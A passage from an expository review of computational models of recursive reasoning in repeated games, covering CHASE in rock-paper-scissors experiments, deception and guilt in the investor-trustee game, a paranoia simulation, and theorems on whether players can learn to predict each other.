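The first scissors produces an update of 0.46. The second produces only 0.13 because it confirms what she already thought. If he had played rock in the second round, her belief would have split between levels 0 and 2 at 0.47 each, an update of 0.45. The measure is large whenever she substantially revises her belief, whichever level gains.

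### Playing against fixed levels

Buergi and colleagues tested the model on 553 people in nine sub-studies. The versions of the game differed in whether they had three or four numbers, whether they showed the last 12 rounds, and whether they were zero-sum. Some participants played each other, and others played programs that followed CHASE's learning rule but stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for a whole block of 40 rounds. The experimenters told everyone that they would face a new human opponent in each block.

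Before fitting the full model, they tested level 0, on which the higher levels build, by comparing a version that tracks the frequency of moves with versions that track payoffs received, payoffs received and forgone, or a mixture of payoffs and frequencies. The frequency version did clearly better in the data from games against programs. The pooled data from games between people also favored it, but the evidence within single sub-studies was much weaker, and players seemed to learn partly from rewards as well.

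The adaptation results come from 86 people who played against all three programs. More than 95 per cent showed some adaptation, and about 80 per cent adapted to every level. On average they beat each program, though their scores fell by about 0.06 points per round with each extra level of the program's reasoning. Within blocks, participants chose the right move against the current opponent more often as the rounds went by. The estimated maximum K was 3 for 79 per cent of participants, which is deeper than one-shot games usually suggest. Participants took longer over rounds in which the model's estimate of their level was higher, though this effect was small.

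A player needs a K of at least 3 to beat a level-2 program, and the experiment didn't reward going higher, so the data can't show the limits of people's reasoning. The levels also don't have to correspond to thoughts about an opponent's thoughts. In the example, the level-3 reply to a habitual rock player was rock. With three options, taking three steps round the circle always returns to the opponent's own favourite, so a player could beat the level-2 program by copying whatever it had played most. She could beat the level-1 program by choosing the move that her own favourite defeats. She might learn either rule by trial and error. Copying would fail with four options, because the third step would land on a different option, but the participants in the scanner played with three.

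### Is CHASE the better model?

Buergi and colleagues scored how well each model predicted each participant's choices, with a penalty for every free parameter (CHASE has five). The rival models they describe are reinforcement learning, fictitious play, EWA, a version of EWA that sets most of its own parameters, and ToMk. They then estimated the probability that each model describes more people than any other model, allowing for chance differences. For CHASE, this probability was practically 1 in the pooled data and above 0.6 in every sub-study.

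A model recovery test simulated players from each model and checked which model the selection procedure picked. The procedure sometimes confused reinforcement learning with the versions of EWA, but never confused CHASE with another model. Only CHASE's simulated players adapted to the programs over a block as people did.

The simulated players in this test faced the same programs as the people in the scanner, and those programs were CHASE players with the belief updating removed. Someone who learns to beat them will look like a CHASE player. The games between people don't have this problem, and CHASE ranked first there too, with a pooled probability above 0.99. But the models compared with CHASE included no k-ToM player, and no player who learns from reward which simple rule to follow, such as copying the opponent.

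Participants seem to have taken the programs for people. In three sessions of 18 people, they sat in cubicles and believed they were playing others in the room, but their opponents included both people and programs. Afterwards they rated how human each opponent had seemed on a five-point scale, and the ratings for people and programs did not differ detectably. Buergi and colleagues had adjusted when and how often the programs made mistakes to achieve this.

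### Belief updates in the brain

Fifty men played the programs in a scanner, and the brain analysis covered the 48 who could beat the level-0 program. After each round, larger belief updates went with more activity in the temporoparietal junction on both sides, the anterior insula (a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) and the upper medial prefrontal cortex. Players with a higher γ showed stronger coupling between the right temporoparietal junction and most of the other regions associated with theory of mind.

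Buergi and colleagues then trained an algorithm to predict the size of the update from activity across the whole brain. They trained it on all participants but one, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for everyone. Within each person, the predicted and model-derived updates correlated at 0.82 on average. When they applied the trained algorithm, unchanged, to 46 people from a sample that was older on average and included women, the correlation was 0.67.

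Each of these correlations is calculated from five points, not from single rounds. The researchers sorted each person's rounds into five bins by the size of the belief update and combined the brain images within each bin, which averaged out most of the noise. When they pooled all participants in the first sample, the correlation was 0.49. Belief updates also shrink as a block goes on, so growing boredom might have produced the pattern, but the pattern remained after they controlled for the passage of time, surprise, reward and response time.

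CHASE computes the updates, so the brain scans test the model only indirectly. They are good evidence that something in the brain changes when, according to CHASE, a player revises her opinion of how deeply her opponent reasons. But a player who switched from one simple rule to another at the same moments, without considering levels of reasoning, would probably have produced much the same signal.

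### Weaker adaptation online

Sohail and colleagues had 185 people in Britain, recruited through the online panel Prolific, play the game. Each participant played 40 rounds in a row against each of the three fixed-level programs, believing the programs were people. CHASE again described the participants best. In the rounds where the fitted model gave one opponent level a probability above 0.5, the researchers counted how often each person was playing one level above the program.

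Against the level-0 program, people played at level 1 more often than at any other level. Against the level-1 program, they played at the correct level 2 more often than at level 3, but not reliably more often than at levels 0 or 1. Against the level-2 program, the correct level was no more common than the others. Participants who adapted in more rounds also earned more, but the correlation was weak (0.16) and could have been due to chance.

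Much of the gap from the Zurich results comes from the maximum level, K. Only 80 of the 184 people whose choices the researchers modelled (43 per cent) had an estimated K of 3. In the model, a person with a lower K cannot believe that she faces a level-2 opponent. The 80 people with a K of 3 did better than the overall result suggests. By the last round of each block, their average belief in the opponent's true level was above the chance value of one third for all three programs. But the researchers estimated K from the same choices, so a person who failed to adapt to the level-2 program was unlikely to be among the 80.

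The two experiments differed in many ways that could matter:

- Sohail's participants had at most three seconds for each choice, and people in the scanner had three to six. If deeper reasoning takes longer, a short deadline will cut it off first.
- The online participants met each program once, while those in the scanner met each one twice.
- The online game was part of a study that took about two hours and included other tests of mentalizing. The participants received £18, and the paper mentions no bonus for winning. Buergi and colleagues converted scores into money, and people in the scanner earned about 69 Swiss francs on average.
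- The Zurich players chose numbers on a circle with arrows showing which number beats which, so that one more step of reasoning was one more step round the circle. The online players used the familiar names and had to work out each step.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The display seems the most likely to matter, because it turns recursive reasoning into counting, but that is a guess. The results may also differ partly because the studies measured adaptation differently. Sohail and colleagues discarded rounds in which no belief was dominant, so a player who is rightly undecided between two levels counts as not having adapted.

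Faster play may leave people even less time to judge how deeply an opponent reasons. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland, 2026), 38 pairs played 300 games face to face, at about 1.4 seconds a game. Players were more likely to win a round when they chose what reinforcement learning predicted, and each standard deviation increase in the prediction's strength multiplied their odds of winning by 1.37. For CHASE the figure was 0.96, a slight disadvantage. The study tested which predictions go with winning, so this is not direct evidence against CHASE, since a rule can describe how people choose without helping them win. Keck and colleagues had also modified CHASE so that it inferred a player's own level from her moves and left out her beliefs about her opponent's level.

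### One player, several labels

Results are confusing to compare across the models because the models number their players from different starting points. In CHASE, level 0 is a player who merely repeats himself, and level 1 is a fictitious player. k-ToM and ToMk start with the fictitious player, who is labeled 0-ToM in k-ToM and whom Hsieh and colleagues describe as holding a first-order belief. A CHASE player with K = 3 therefore reasons about as deeply as a 2-ToM player. Devaine and colleagues extended influence learning by one step with 2-Inf, a player who allows for an opponent who is an influence learner.

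The matches in the table are approximate. For instance, an influence learner infers her opponent's belief from his moves, while 1-ToM and a level-2 CHASE player infer it from their own moves. k-ToM players from 2-ToM upwards and CHASE players with a K of 2 or more can also adjust to opponents who reason less deeply than the row implies.

| What the player does | Order of theory of mind | Influence-learning papers | k-ToM | CHASE |
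|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her own frequent moves | Zero | No label | No label | Level 0 |
| Repeats what has paid (reinforcement learning) | Zero | Zero-order belief | No label | Level 0 with a different learning rule |
| Responds to the opponent's past moves (fictitious play) | Zero | First-order belief | 0-ToM | Level 1 |
| Allows for an opponent who learns from her moves (influence learning) | First | Second-order belief | 1-ToM | Level 2 |
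| Allows for an opponent who does that too | Second | 2-Inf | 2-ToM | Level 3 |

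## How do players infer goals and intentions?

In hide-and-seek, the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors, each player knows what the other wants. The hunters in Yoshida and colleagues' stag hunt had to work out how deeply a partner reasoned, but they too knew what a stag and a rabbit were worth to him. In everyday life, people are often unsure of each other's goals. A new business partner may be fair or greedy, and a colleague who offers advice may want to help or to get ahead. Someone who works out what her partner wants can also predict his choices in situations that are new to both of them, where his past moves are of little use.

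### Ten rounds of trust

In the investor-trustee game, an investor receives 20 units of money each round and chooses how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The same two people play ten rounds, whereas each lender in the earlier trust game played only once. If both players cared only about money and reasoned backwards from the last round, the trustee would return nothing and the investor would send nothing. In practice, investors send money, and many trustees return an even split in the tenth round, when they have nothing more to gain.

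Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* (2008), and Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, explain this by a dislike of coming out ahead:

utility = own money − guilt · max(own money − partner's money, 0)

If the trustee is ahead and keeps one more unit, he gains 1 and widens the gap by 2, so the unit is worth 1 − 2 · guilt to him. With guilt below 0.5 he prefers to keep everything, and with guilt above 0.5 he prefers an even split. Hula and colleagues use three types: "greedy" (guilt 0), "pragmatic" (0.4) and "guilty" (1). A pragmatic trustee gains only 0.2 from each extra unit he keeps, so if his choices are at all noisy he will often return something.

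### What a small repayment reveals

Suppose the investor sends all 20, so the trustee receives 60. If he considers only the current round and chooses by softmax with λ = 1/3, the value Hula and colleagues use, he will make each repayment with these probabilities:

| Repayment | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | Greedy | Pragmatic | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.964 | 0.522 | 0.000 |
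| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.034 | 0.268 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.137 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.932 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

The investor initially gives each type a probability of one third. The trustee repays 10. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he is pragmatic rises to 0.268 / (0.034 + 0.268 + 0.001) = 0.88. The probability that he is greedy falls to 0.11, and she can practically rule out that he is guilty. If she sends 20 again, she should expect about 7 back, down from about 13.

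She expects to lose 7 in the first round, since even 13 is less than the 20 she sent, but she learns about the trustee's type from his repayment. If he is guilty, she will gain about 10 in each of the nine remaining rounds, and a one-in-three chance of that 90 is worth more than the 7. She would have learned less from a smaller investment. If she had sent 10 and he had repaid 5 of his 30, which is the same share, her probabilities would have been 0.26 for greedy, 0.52 for pragmatic and 0.22 for guilty. In Ray and colleagues' simulations, some investors open with the full 20 to learn more about the trustee.

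Players in Hula and colleagues' model learn more slowly than Bayes' rule implies, because the model uses an approximation. Each type has a count that starts at 1, and after every repayment the investor adds to it the probability that a trustee of that type would have repaid that amount. A repayment of 10 raises the probability of a pragmatic trustee only from 0.33 to 0.38. Even if every repayment fitted one type perfectly and the others not at all, that type's count after nine rounds would be 10 out of a total of 12, a probability of only 0.83. Some of the simulated investors' caution may therefore come from the approximation.

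### When the hidden state includes another mind

So far the trustee has not thought about what his repayment teaches the investor. To include this, both papers use a framework from artificial intelligence, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) built it from the ordinary version, which describes one person acting in a world she can't fully see.

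Their example has two doors, and a player gains 10 if she opens the one with a prize behind it and loses 100 if she opens the one with a tiger. She can instead listen for a growl, which loses her 1, and she hears the correct side 85 per cent of the time. In her last round, she should open a door only if she is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is, because at 90 per cent her expected payoff from opening the other door is 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 100 = −1, the same as from listening. One growl makes her 85 per cent sure, and two from the same side make her 97 per cent sure.

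Now a second person joins her. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so the growls she has heard so far become worthless. In the ordinary framework she could only treat him as noise, for example as a fixed chance that a door opens. In the interactive one, the hidden state has two parts, the location of the tiger and a model of the other person, which includes what he believes, wants and can hear. After each round she does three things:

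1. She uses her model of him to predict what he did.
2. She works out where the tiger probably is, given his likely action and what she heard.
3. She revises the beliefs in her model of him according to what he probably heard.

Neither player can see or directly change the other's model. Each can influence the other's beliefs only through actions the other notices. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow "subintentional" models, such as fictitious play, which predict the other player's actions without attributing beliefs or preferences to that player.

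A player's model of an opponent may contain the opponent's model of the player, and so on, so modelers cut the chain off at a finite depth. Even then, a player at level l who considers M models at each level has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary decision problems.

The trust game is simpler because both players see every payment, and only the partner's guilt is hidden. A first-order investor infers the trustee's guilt, a second-order trustee knows that the investor is doing this, and a third-order investor knows that the trustee knows. (The papers number their levels one lower, so their level 0 is first-order here.) Each player also plans 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead. Hula and colleagues group investments and repayments into five sizes each. This still leaves about 1.8 billion ways to play seven rounds, so their program samples about 25,000 possible futures.

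They also proved that players of some different orders behave identically in this game. A first-order trustee believes that nothing he does will change how the investor sees him, so he has no reason to plan and repays just as a zero-order trustee would. A second-order investor expects to face a first-order trustee, so she makes the same forecasts as a first-order investor, and the two cannot be distinguished by their play over ten rounds. First- and third-order investors do behave differently, as do first- and second-order trustees.

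### Repaying more than is fair

A second-order trustee can profit by hiding his type. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated games, the trustee has a guilt of 0.3, and the investor thinks that 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely. She sends 15 and he returns 30 of the 45 he receives, which leaves him with 15 and her with 35. Her probability that his guilt is 0.7 rises to about 0.75, and she sends 20 in the second round. He then returns less and she cuts her investments, so he tries to win her back in rounds 5 and 7.

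Hula and colleagues call it coaxing when a trustee overpays at first. In their simulations, guilty trustees do this to persuade a hesitant investor to cooperate sooner, while pragmatic trustees do it to exploit her. A first-order investor keeps believing that a pragmatic trustee is guilty until almost the end of the game. A third-order investor can't decide which type he is, and reduces her investments soon after he turns greedy.

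Depth of reasoning alone doesn't protect an investor. A third-order investor who plans only two rounds ahead loses out for almost the whole game to a second-order trustee who plans seven ahead. A trustee who plans only two rounds ahead can't keep up the deception, because he takes his profit too early. To deceive successfully, a trustee needs to model what the investor will conclude and plan far enough ahead to wait.

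### Do real investors play like this?

Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, fitted an earlier version of the model, with a horizon of two rounds, to 195 pairs of people. About half of the investors (102) were classified at the lowest depth of thought. They invested little throughout and earned significantly less than the 49 investors at the middle level and the 44 at the highest. Investors at the highest level also cut their investments towards the end, as an investor should if she expects the trustee to stop repaying.

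Hula and colleagues later found that this fit depended on an approximation that kept investors at the lowest level from learning anything about their partner. Without it, the model would have predicted the investors' choices worse than random guessing. The half of investors whom the model placed at the lowest level therefore looked more like people who didn't revise their view of the trustee at all than people who reasoned shallowly about his goals.

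A model with three guilt types and a variable planning horizon gives the choices that investors and trustees actually made a typical probability of about 31 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options. Fitting the model to simulated players recovered their guilt reliably but slightly overestimated the trustees' depth. An investor who planned seven rounds ahead often looked like one who planned two ahead if her partner was short-sighted, because planning further ahead doesn't help her against someone who can't keep to a plan.

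Beating random guessing is only a weak test of a model. Xiang and colleagues also fitted a reinforcement learner that disliked inequality, but it did best when it learned nothing and chose at random, so it added little to the comparison with chance. Hula and colleagues compared their model only with chance and with earlier versions of itself. People in this game tend to invest about as much as they did in the previous round, or adjust a little after a good or bad repayment. Comparison with a model of that habit, with no inference about guilt, would be a much harder test.

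The fitted numbers can still help describe differences between groups. For example, *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018) used the model to compare adults who had received an early-childhood intervention with adults who had not, and found that the first group planned further ahead as investors.

### A partner who changes sides

A trustee's guilt stays the same for all ten rounds, but people's intentions can change. Philippe, Janet and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, had 31 people play 163 rounds of a card game in a brain scanner. In each round they chose a red or a black card and won ten cents if the other player chose the same colour. They believed the other player was a person and were not told that player's goal. They were actually playing against a program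 that predicted their choices from their last two choices and outcomes. It switched without warning between choosing the colour it predicted, for ten rounds at a time, and choosing the other colour, for thirteen rounds at a time.

Participants won 60 per cent of the cooperative rounds and 44 per cent of the competitive ones. This gap doesn't show that they could tell the two kinds of round apart, because a player could produce almost the same gap without thinking about the program's intentions. Suppose a player's habits make one colour 70 per cent likely in every round, and the program estimates this correctly. When cooperating, the program chooses that colour 70 per cent of the time, so the two match with probability 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58. When competing, it chooses that colour 30 per cent of the time, and they match with probability 0.42.

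Better evidence comes from how participants responded to the program's moves. A cooperative partner should keep the same colour after a match and change it after a mismatch. When the program had just followed this pattern, participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to stay with their own colour. Winning the previous round made them 16 points more likely to stay.

Philippe and colleagues compared models that differed in whether they included theory of mind, used Bayesian updating, and allowed for changing intentions. The models without theory of mind were a reinforcement learner, a win-stay/lose-shift rule, a player with a fixed bias, and a learner that looked for short patterns in the program's moves. The models with theory of mind were influence learning and 1-ToM, each in cooperative, competitive, and mixed versions.

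The best was the mixed version of influence learning, in which two influence learners run side by side. They differ only in the sign of the influence term. Suppose a participant has just played red. The cooperative learner expects the partner to move towards red, because he wants to match her, and the competitive learner expects him to move away from it. Each learner produces a value V for staying with red, and the player combines the two:

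w = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δ − δ])), where Δ = |V_coop| − |V_comp|

V = w · V_coop + (1 − w) · V_comp

The weight w is the probability that the partner is cooperating, and δ is a personal bias towards suspicion. Philippe and colleagues call the size of V a learner's reliability, but it measures how strongly the learner favours one option, not how often it has been right. A learner that strongly favours the wrong option will influence the player until prediction errors have shrunk its values.

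The probability that this model described more of the participants than any other was 0.98. Its simulated choices also reproduced the response to the program's cooperative moves, which neither the cooperative nor the competitive learner did alone. However, fictitious play was left out of the main comparison because it failed the model recovery tests, so the result doesn't show how well a player could do by simply tracking the program's colours. The effect on behaviour is also small. Against the same program moves, the simulated cooperative learner stayed with its colour 52.1 per cent of the time and the competitive one 50.8 per cent.

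Activity in the ventral striatum (a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards) and the lower medial prefrontal cortex correlated with Δ, even after the researchers controlled for whether the participant had just won. The right temporoparietal junction responded more strongly to prediction errors in rounds that the model classified as competitive. After a surprising loss, participants were more likely to stay with their colour in rounds that the model classified as cooperative, but the program's actual mode made no detectable difference. Participants may have been responding to their beliefs about their partner rather than to what the partner was doing. But the model's estimates of those beliefs come from the same choices it explains, so this result is not independent evidence for them.

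### Pretending to be random

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates players who, unlike Philippe's program, try to hide what they are doing. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if he rejects, neither gets anything.

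The simplest senders have no theory of mind. Some make random offers regardless of what the receiver does. Others start by offering nothing, raise their offer after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance, and always keep a minimum share for themselves. A first-order receiver tries to work out which type of sender he faces. He rejects offers from a sender who reacts until they reach about half, but accepts anything above his own minimum from a random sender, since rejecting an offer would not improve the next one.

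A second-order sender opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4 to make the receiver conclude that she is random, since a reactive sender would almost never make such an offer. From then on she makes the lowest offer he will accept. He can't detect the deception using Bayes' rule, because a truly random sender is as likely to make the same low offer every time as to produce any other particular sequence.

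A third-order receiver expects this trick and responds by rejecting low offers so that the sender will think he has a high minimum. If she had been holding out for a large share, she then raises her offers. She still earns more than he does, but her advantage shrinks.

### Seeing strategy where there is none

The same depth can hurt a third-order receiver when the sender is simple. He assumes that any sender with a purpose is a second-order one, so he suspects that random offers may be part of a trick. This suspicion does him little harm, but on average he needs five rounds to accept that a random sender is really random, while a first-order receiver needs two.

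The receiver loses much more against a reactive sender. He doesn't consider that she might be reactive, and her opening offer of nothing doesn't look like that of a second-order sender pretending to be random. He therefore concludes that she is random and accepts almost everything. Since she raises her offers only after a rejection, they stay low, and he never sees evidence that he is wrong.

Alon and colleagues offer these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people see hostile plans behind innocent behaviour. The delay with random senders fits this description. The more harmful mistake fits it less well, because the receiver wrongly concludes that nothing he does matters, rather than fearing a plot. Alon and colleagues compare this to helplessness. Odd behaviour also has to look deliberate to seem threatening. When they made everyone's choices much noisier, the third-order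 receiver took a random sender for a harmless second-order sender who made mistakes.

Both errors come from assuming that a purposeful opponent reasons exactly one level below oneself. A CHASE player with a high enough maximum level would still consider it possible that the opponent is simple, and could revise that belief. Alon and colleagues agree that allowing for a mixture of levels may solve the problem, though it takes more computation. But nearly all of the people who played Buergi and colleagues' fixed-level programs adapted to them, so the explanation is incomplete. One possible addition is that people with paranoia are slower to lower their estimate of how deeply others reason.

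### What patients have shown

All of Alon and colleagues' results come from simulations. They cite studies linking persecutory delusions to blaming bad events on other people's malice, and borderline personality disorder to reading too much intention into sparse social cues. Those studies make the theory plausible, but they don't measure recursive depth in a game. Other research on games links paranoia to rigid beliefs about a partner, which could keep someone suspicious even if they reason no deeper than usual.

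The trust game provides data from patients, although not from people selected for paranoia. In 55 of the pairs that Hula and colleagues analysed, the trustee had borderline personality disorder. These trustees had lower estimated guilt than anonymous healthy ones, meaning less concern for fairness, but they were not estimated to reason more deeply. Healthy investors paired with them had lower estimated depth of reasoning and shorter planning horizons than investors with anonymous healthy partners. The same was true of investors whose healthy trustees came from poorer backgrounds, so the effect is not specific to the disorder. An investor's estimates partly reflect her partner's behaviour, so it is risky to treat them as her own traits.

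Alon and colleagues propose a direct test, in which people play the offer game against programs of different depths. They predict that people with high levels of paranoia will treat simple senders as if they were strategic, but will do as well as anyone else against the deceptive second-order sender. People with impaired theory of mind should have the most trouble with that sender, so the experiment could show whether paranoia involves too much theory of mind or too little.

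## Can two players both predict each other?

A level-3 seeker correctly predicts a level-2 hider, and a level-2 hider correctly predicts a level-1 seeker. The two players cannot both be right about each other, because each would have to reason exactly one level deeper than the other.

In hide-and-seek, exactly one player predicts the other correctly in each round, whatever their levels of reasoning and however they make their predictions. The seeker looks where she expects the hider, and the hider avoids the side where he expects her. If she finds him, his prediction was wrong, and otherwise hers was.

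Both players can be right only about probabilities. If each chooses evenly at random and expects the other to do the same, both forecasts are perfect, although neither player can name the other's next move. Sophisticated EWA with α = α′ = 1 assumes that forecasts match choices in this way. Economists have also asked whether players could learn to make such forecasts.

### Going round in circles

Suppose each player expects the other to repeat the last move, and both start on the left. The seeker then looks left, left, right, right while the hider goes left, right, right, left, and the pattern repeats. Each player's forecasts are wrong half the time, although anyone watching could predict every move. If only the seeker thinks one step further, she expects the hider to avoid the side where she last looked, and she finds him every time.

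Cycles like this can look like equilibrium play. Over four rounds, each player chooses each side twice and each of the four combinations occurs once, matching the average frequencies under random play. Only the order of the moves distinguishes the cycle from random play.

A game with more options can also reveal how deeply the players reason. Suppose two players each pick one of twelve numbers arranged in a circle, and a player wins by landing exactly one step ahead of the other. They start on the same number. If each expects the other to repeat that number, both move one place. If each expects the other to move one place, both move two. Whenever they reason to the same depth they tie, because each underestimates the other by one step, and the number of places they move each round shows that depth.

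### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the most hopeful answer to whether players can learn to predict each other. In their model, players repeat a game forever and know their own payoffs. Each starts with probabilities over the other's possible strategies, which are complete plans for what to do after any history of play. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose whatever maximises their own long-run payoff, giving later rounds somewhat less weight. The main condition is that the players' beliefs are compatible with what they actually do. It is enough for each player to give some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy, a condition economists call a grain of truth.

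To see why a grain of truth is enough, suppose the seeker is 99 per cent sure that the hider chooses at random and gives only 1 per cent to the truth, which is that he alternates, starting on the left. Each of his moves has a probability of 1 under alternation and one half under random choice, so the odds in favour of alternation double every round. After ten rounds she gives alternation a probability of 91 per cent and forecasts his next move with probability 0.96. A false hypothesis can remain plausible to her only if it predicts his moves about as well as the true one, so her forecasts improve even if she never rules it out.

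If both players forecast accurately and respond optimally to their forecasts, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because each is responding optimally to what the other does. The players in Kalai and Lehrer's model end up close to one.

The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* lists some qualifications. The equilibrium is of the repeated game as a whole, so patient players may settle into any of many patterns, including ones that would make no sense in a single round. The forecasts also become accurate only for what actually happens, so a player who wrongly believes that her partner would punish any change of routine can keep to the routine and never learn that she is wrong.

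The alternating hider also shows how demanding the condition is. Kalai and Lehrer require both players to optimise, and each must have allowed in advance for the plan the other chooses by optimising. The hider isn't optimising, because he would not alternate if he thought the seeker might learn.

### The plan nobody expected

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed how easily players can fail to allow for each other's plans. His example uses matching pennies but works the same way in hide-and-seek. Each player thinks the other plans to always choose left, always choose right, or choose randomly with equal odds every round. If both really followed one of these plans, both would learn to forecast correctly.

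But none of the three is a best response to such beliefs. The seeker should watch where the hider goes first and then keep looking there, because he may be someone who never moves. The hider should likewise avoid the side where the seeker first looked.

Suppose both choose left in the first round. She keeps looking left, while he moves to the right and stays there. She has now seen him on both sides, so she has ruled out both fixed plans and is certain that he is choosing at random. Both sides then seem equally good to her, and she may as well keep looking left. Even if he hid on the right a thousand times in a row, she would attribute it to chance, because she has already ruled out every other explanation she considered.

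Each player followed a plan that the other had considered impossible. Adding these plans to the ones the players consider possible doesn't help, because the best response to the larger set is even more complicated. For example, if each player believes that the other remembers at most the last five rounds, the best response requires remembering more than five.

A player also cannot guarantee accurate forecasts by treating every strategy as possible. For any forecasting rule the seeker uses, the hider could have a strategy of going right whenever the rule gives left a higher probability, and left otherwise. The seeker's forecast would then be off by at least one half in every round.

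Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, turned this into a general theorem. He asked for beliefs that meet three conditions:

- Learnability: if each player follows a strategy that the other considers possible, both come to forecast accurately.
- Diversity: a player who considers a strategy possible also considers simple variants of it possible, such as the same plan with left and right swapped.
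- Consistency: the strategies that each player considers possible include a best response for the other.

In a large class of games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, no beliefs meet all three conditions. In the proof, each of the seeker's plans has what Nachbar calls an evil twin, a hider whose moves would make her regret the plan once she had learned to predict them. In hide-and-seek, the evil twin of a fixed plan is the hider who always hides where the seeker won't look. Diversity means that the seeker considers the evil twin possible, and learnability means that she would learn to predict him. Her plan therefore can't be a best response to her beliefs, and neither can any other plan on the list.

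The result holds for players who optimise only approximately, as long as the errors are small enough. It can fail in games where one option is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, such as the prisoner's dilemma when players care mainly about the present.

Two fictitious players violate consistency, because each expects the other to draw moves from a fixed distribution and neither does. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that they are the more sophisticated one. Two k-ToM players of the same order also each believe this. Nachbar argues that some naivety is unavoidable, so the models are not entirely to blame.

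Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players don't need to be able to learn every strategy. In a game where two people earn something only by choosing differently, the evil twin of "always left" also goes left forever and earns nothing. A player doesn't need to be able to predict an opponent who plays so badly. If only optimal play has to be learnable, the theorem no longer applies to many coordination games, at least when the players are patient enough. It still applies to hide-and-seek, because there the evil twin is a hider playing optimally.

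### Cones, cokes and exact indifference

Nachbar's theorem concerns which beliefs are sensible, but Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a failure of prediction that holds whatever the players believe and however they learn from each other's moves.

In their example, two people each turn a coin to heads or tails once a day. If both show heads, B buys A an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these things. Each taste is fixed before play begins and could be any number within some range.

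Suppose that both are good at predicting each other. If A's forecast led him to a definite choice, B would foresee it and make a definite choice too, and one of them would be wrong, as in hide-and-seek. Both can forecast well only if they randomise. But a strictly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B expects heads from A with probability 0.127, she needs

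0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake)

where u is the value she puts on each outcome. Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten days there are about a million possible histories, and so at most a million possible forecasts. Her tastes come from a continuous range, and the chance that they satisfy one of a million exact equations is zero. This remains true however long the game lasts.

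The example assumes that players care only about the current round, but the full theorem allows any degree of patience. It covers any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria require both players to randomize over all their options. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs once, before play starts, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium.

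This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's result, because with a continuous range of tastes each possible opponent has probability zero, so beliefs may contain no grain of truth. If tastes could take only a few values, players whose beliefs met Kalai and Lehrer's condition would converge to equilibrium.

The theorem also depends on exact optimisation. A softmax player randomises even when it is not indifferent between its actions, so two softmax players can correctly predict each other's action probabilities, as they do in a quantal response equilibrium.

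Another approach is for players to abandon Bayes' rule when it fails. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young describe players who test a hypothesis about the opponent against his recent moves and replace it if it fails the test. Such a player would soon reject the hypothesis that a hider who has gone right a thousand times is choosing at random.

### Learning without knowing what the other wants

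Foster and Young's players don't know each other's payoffs. Many learning rules don't use the opponent's payoffs either, only the player's own payoffs and the past moves. Economists call these rules uncoupled. Reinforcement learning, fictitious play and EWA are examples. Influence learning, sophisticated EWA and k-ToM use the opponent's payoffs to predict his moves, so they are not uncoupled.

Schipper's *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) summarises two results by the economists Hart and Mas-Colell. In 2003 they showed that no deterministic uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, and in 2006 that some uncoupled rules with random choices do. Randomness helps because it lets the players search. For example, suppose that each player, without knowing the other's payoffs, repeats her last move if it was a best response to the other's last move, and otherwise picks at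 random. If the payoffs have no ties and the game has an equilibrium without randomisation, two such players will eventually reach one and stay there.

Ignoring the opponent's payoffs can keep a player from reaching equilibrium, as in the hide-and-seek game where the hider scores 3 for hiding successfully on the left. If he keeps choosing evenly, as he should in equilibrium, his moves look the same as in the even game. An uncoupled seeker then can't learn that the payoffs differ and keeps looking left half the time, instead of the three quarters that equilibrium requires. The hider earns 1 point a round on average, against 0.75 in equilibrium.

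### Who would keep a rule that others can teach?

Schipper uses this weakness to ask whether anyone has reason to stick to an uncoupled rule that reliably reaches equilibrium. His main example is a simplified market with two firms, run by Rowena and Colin. Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
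| Rowena produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

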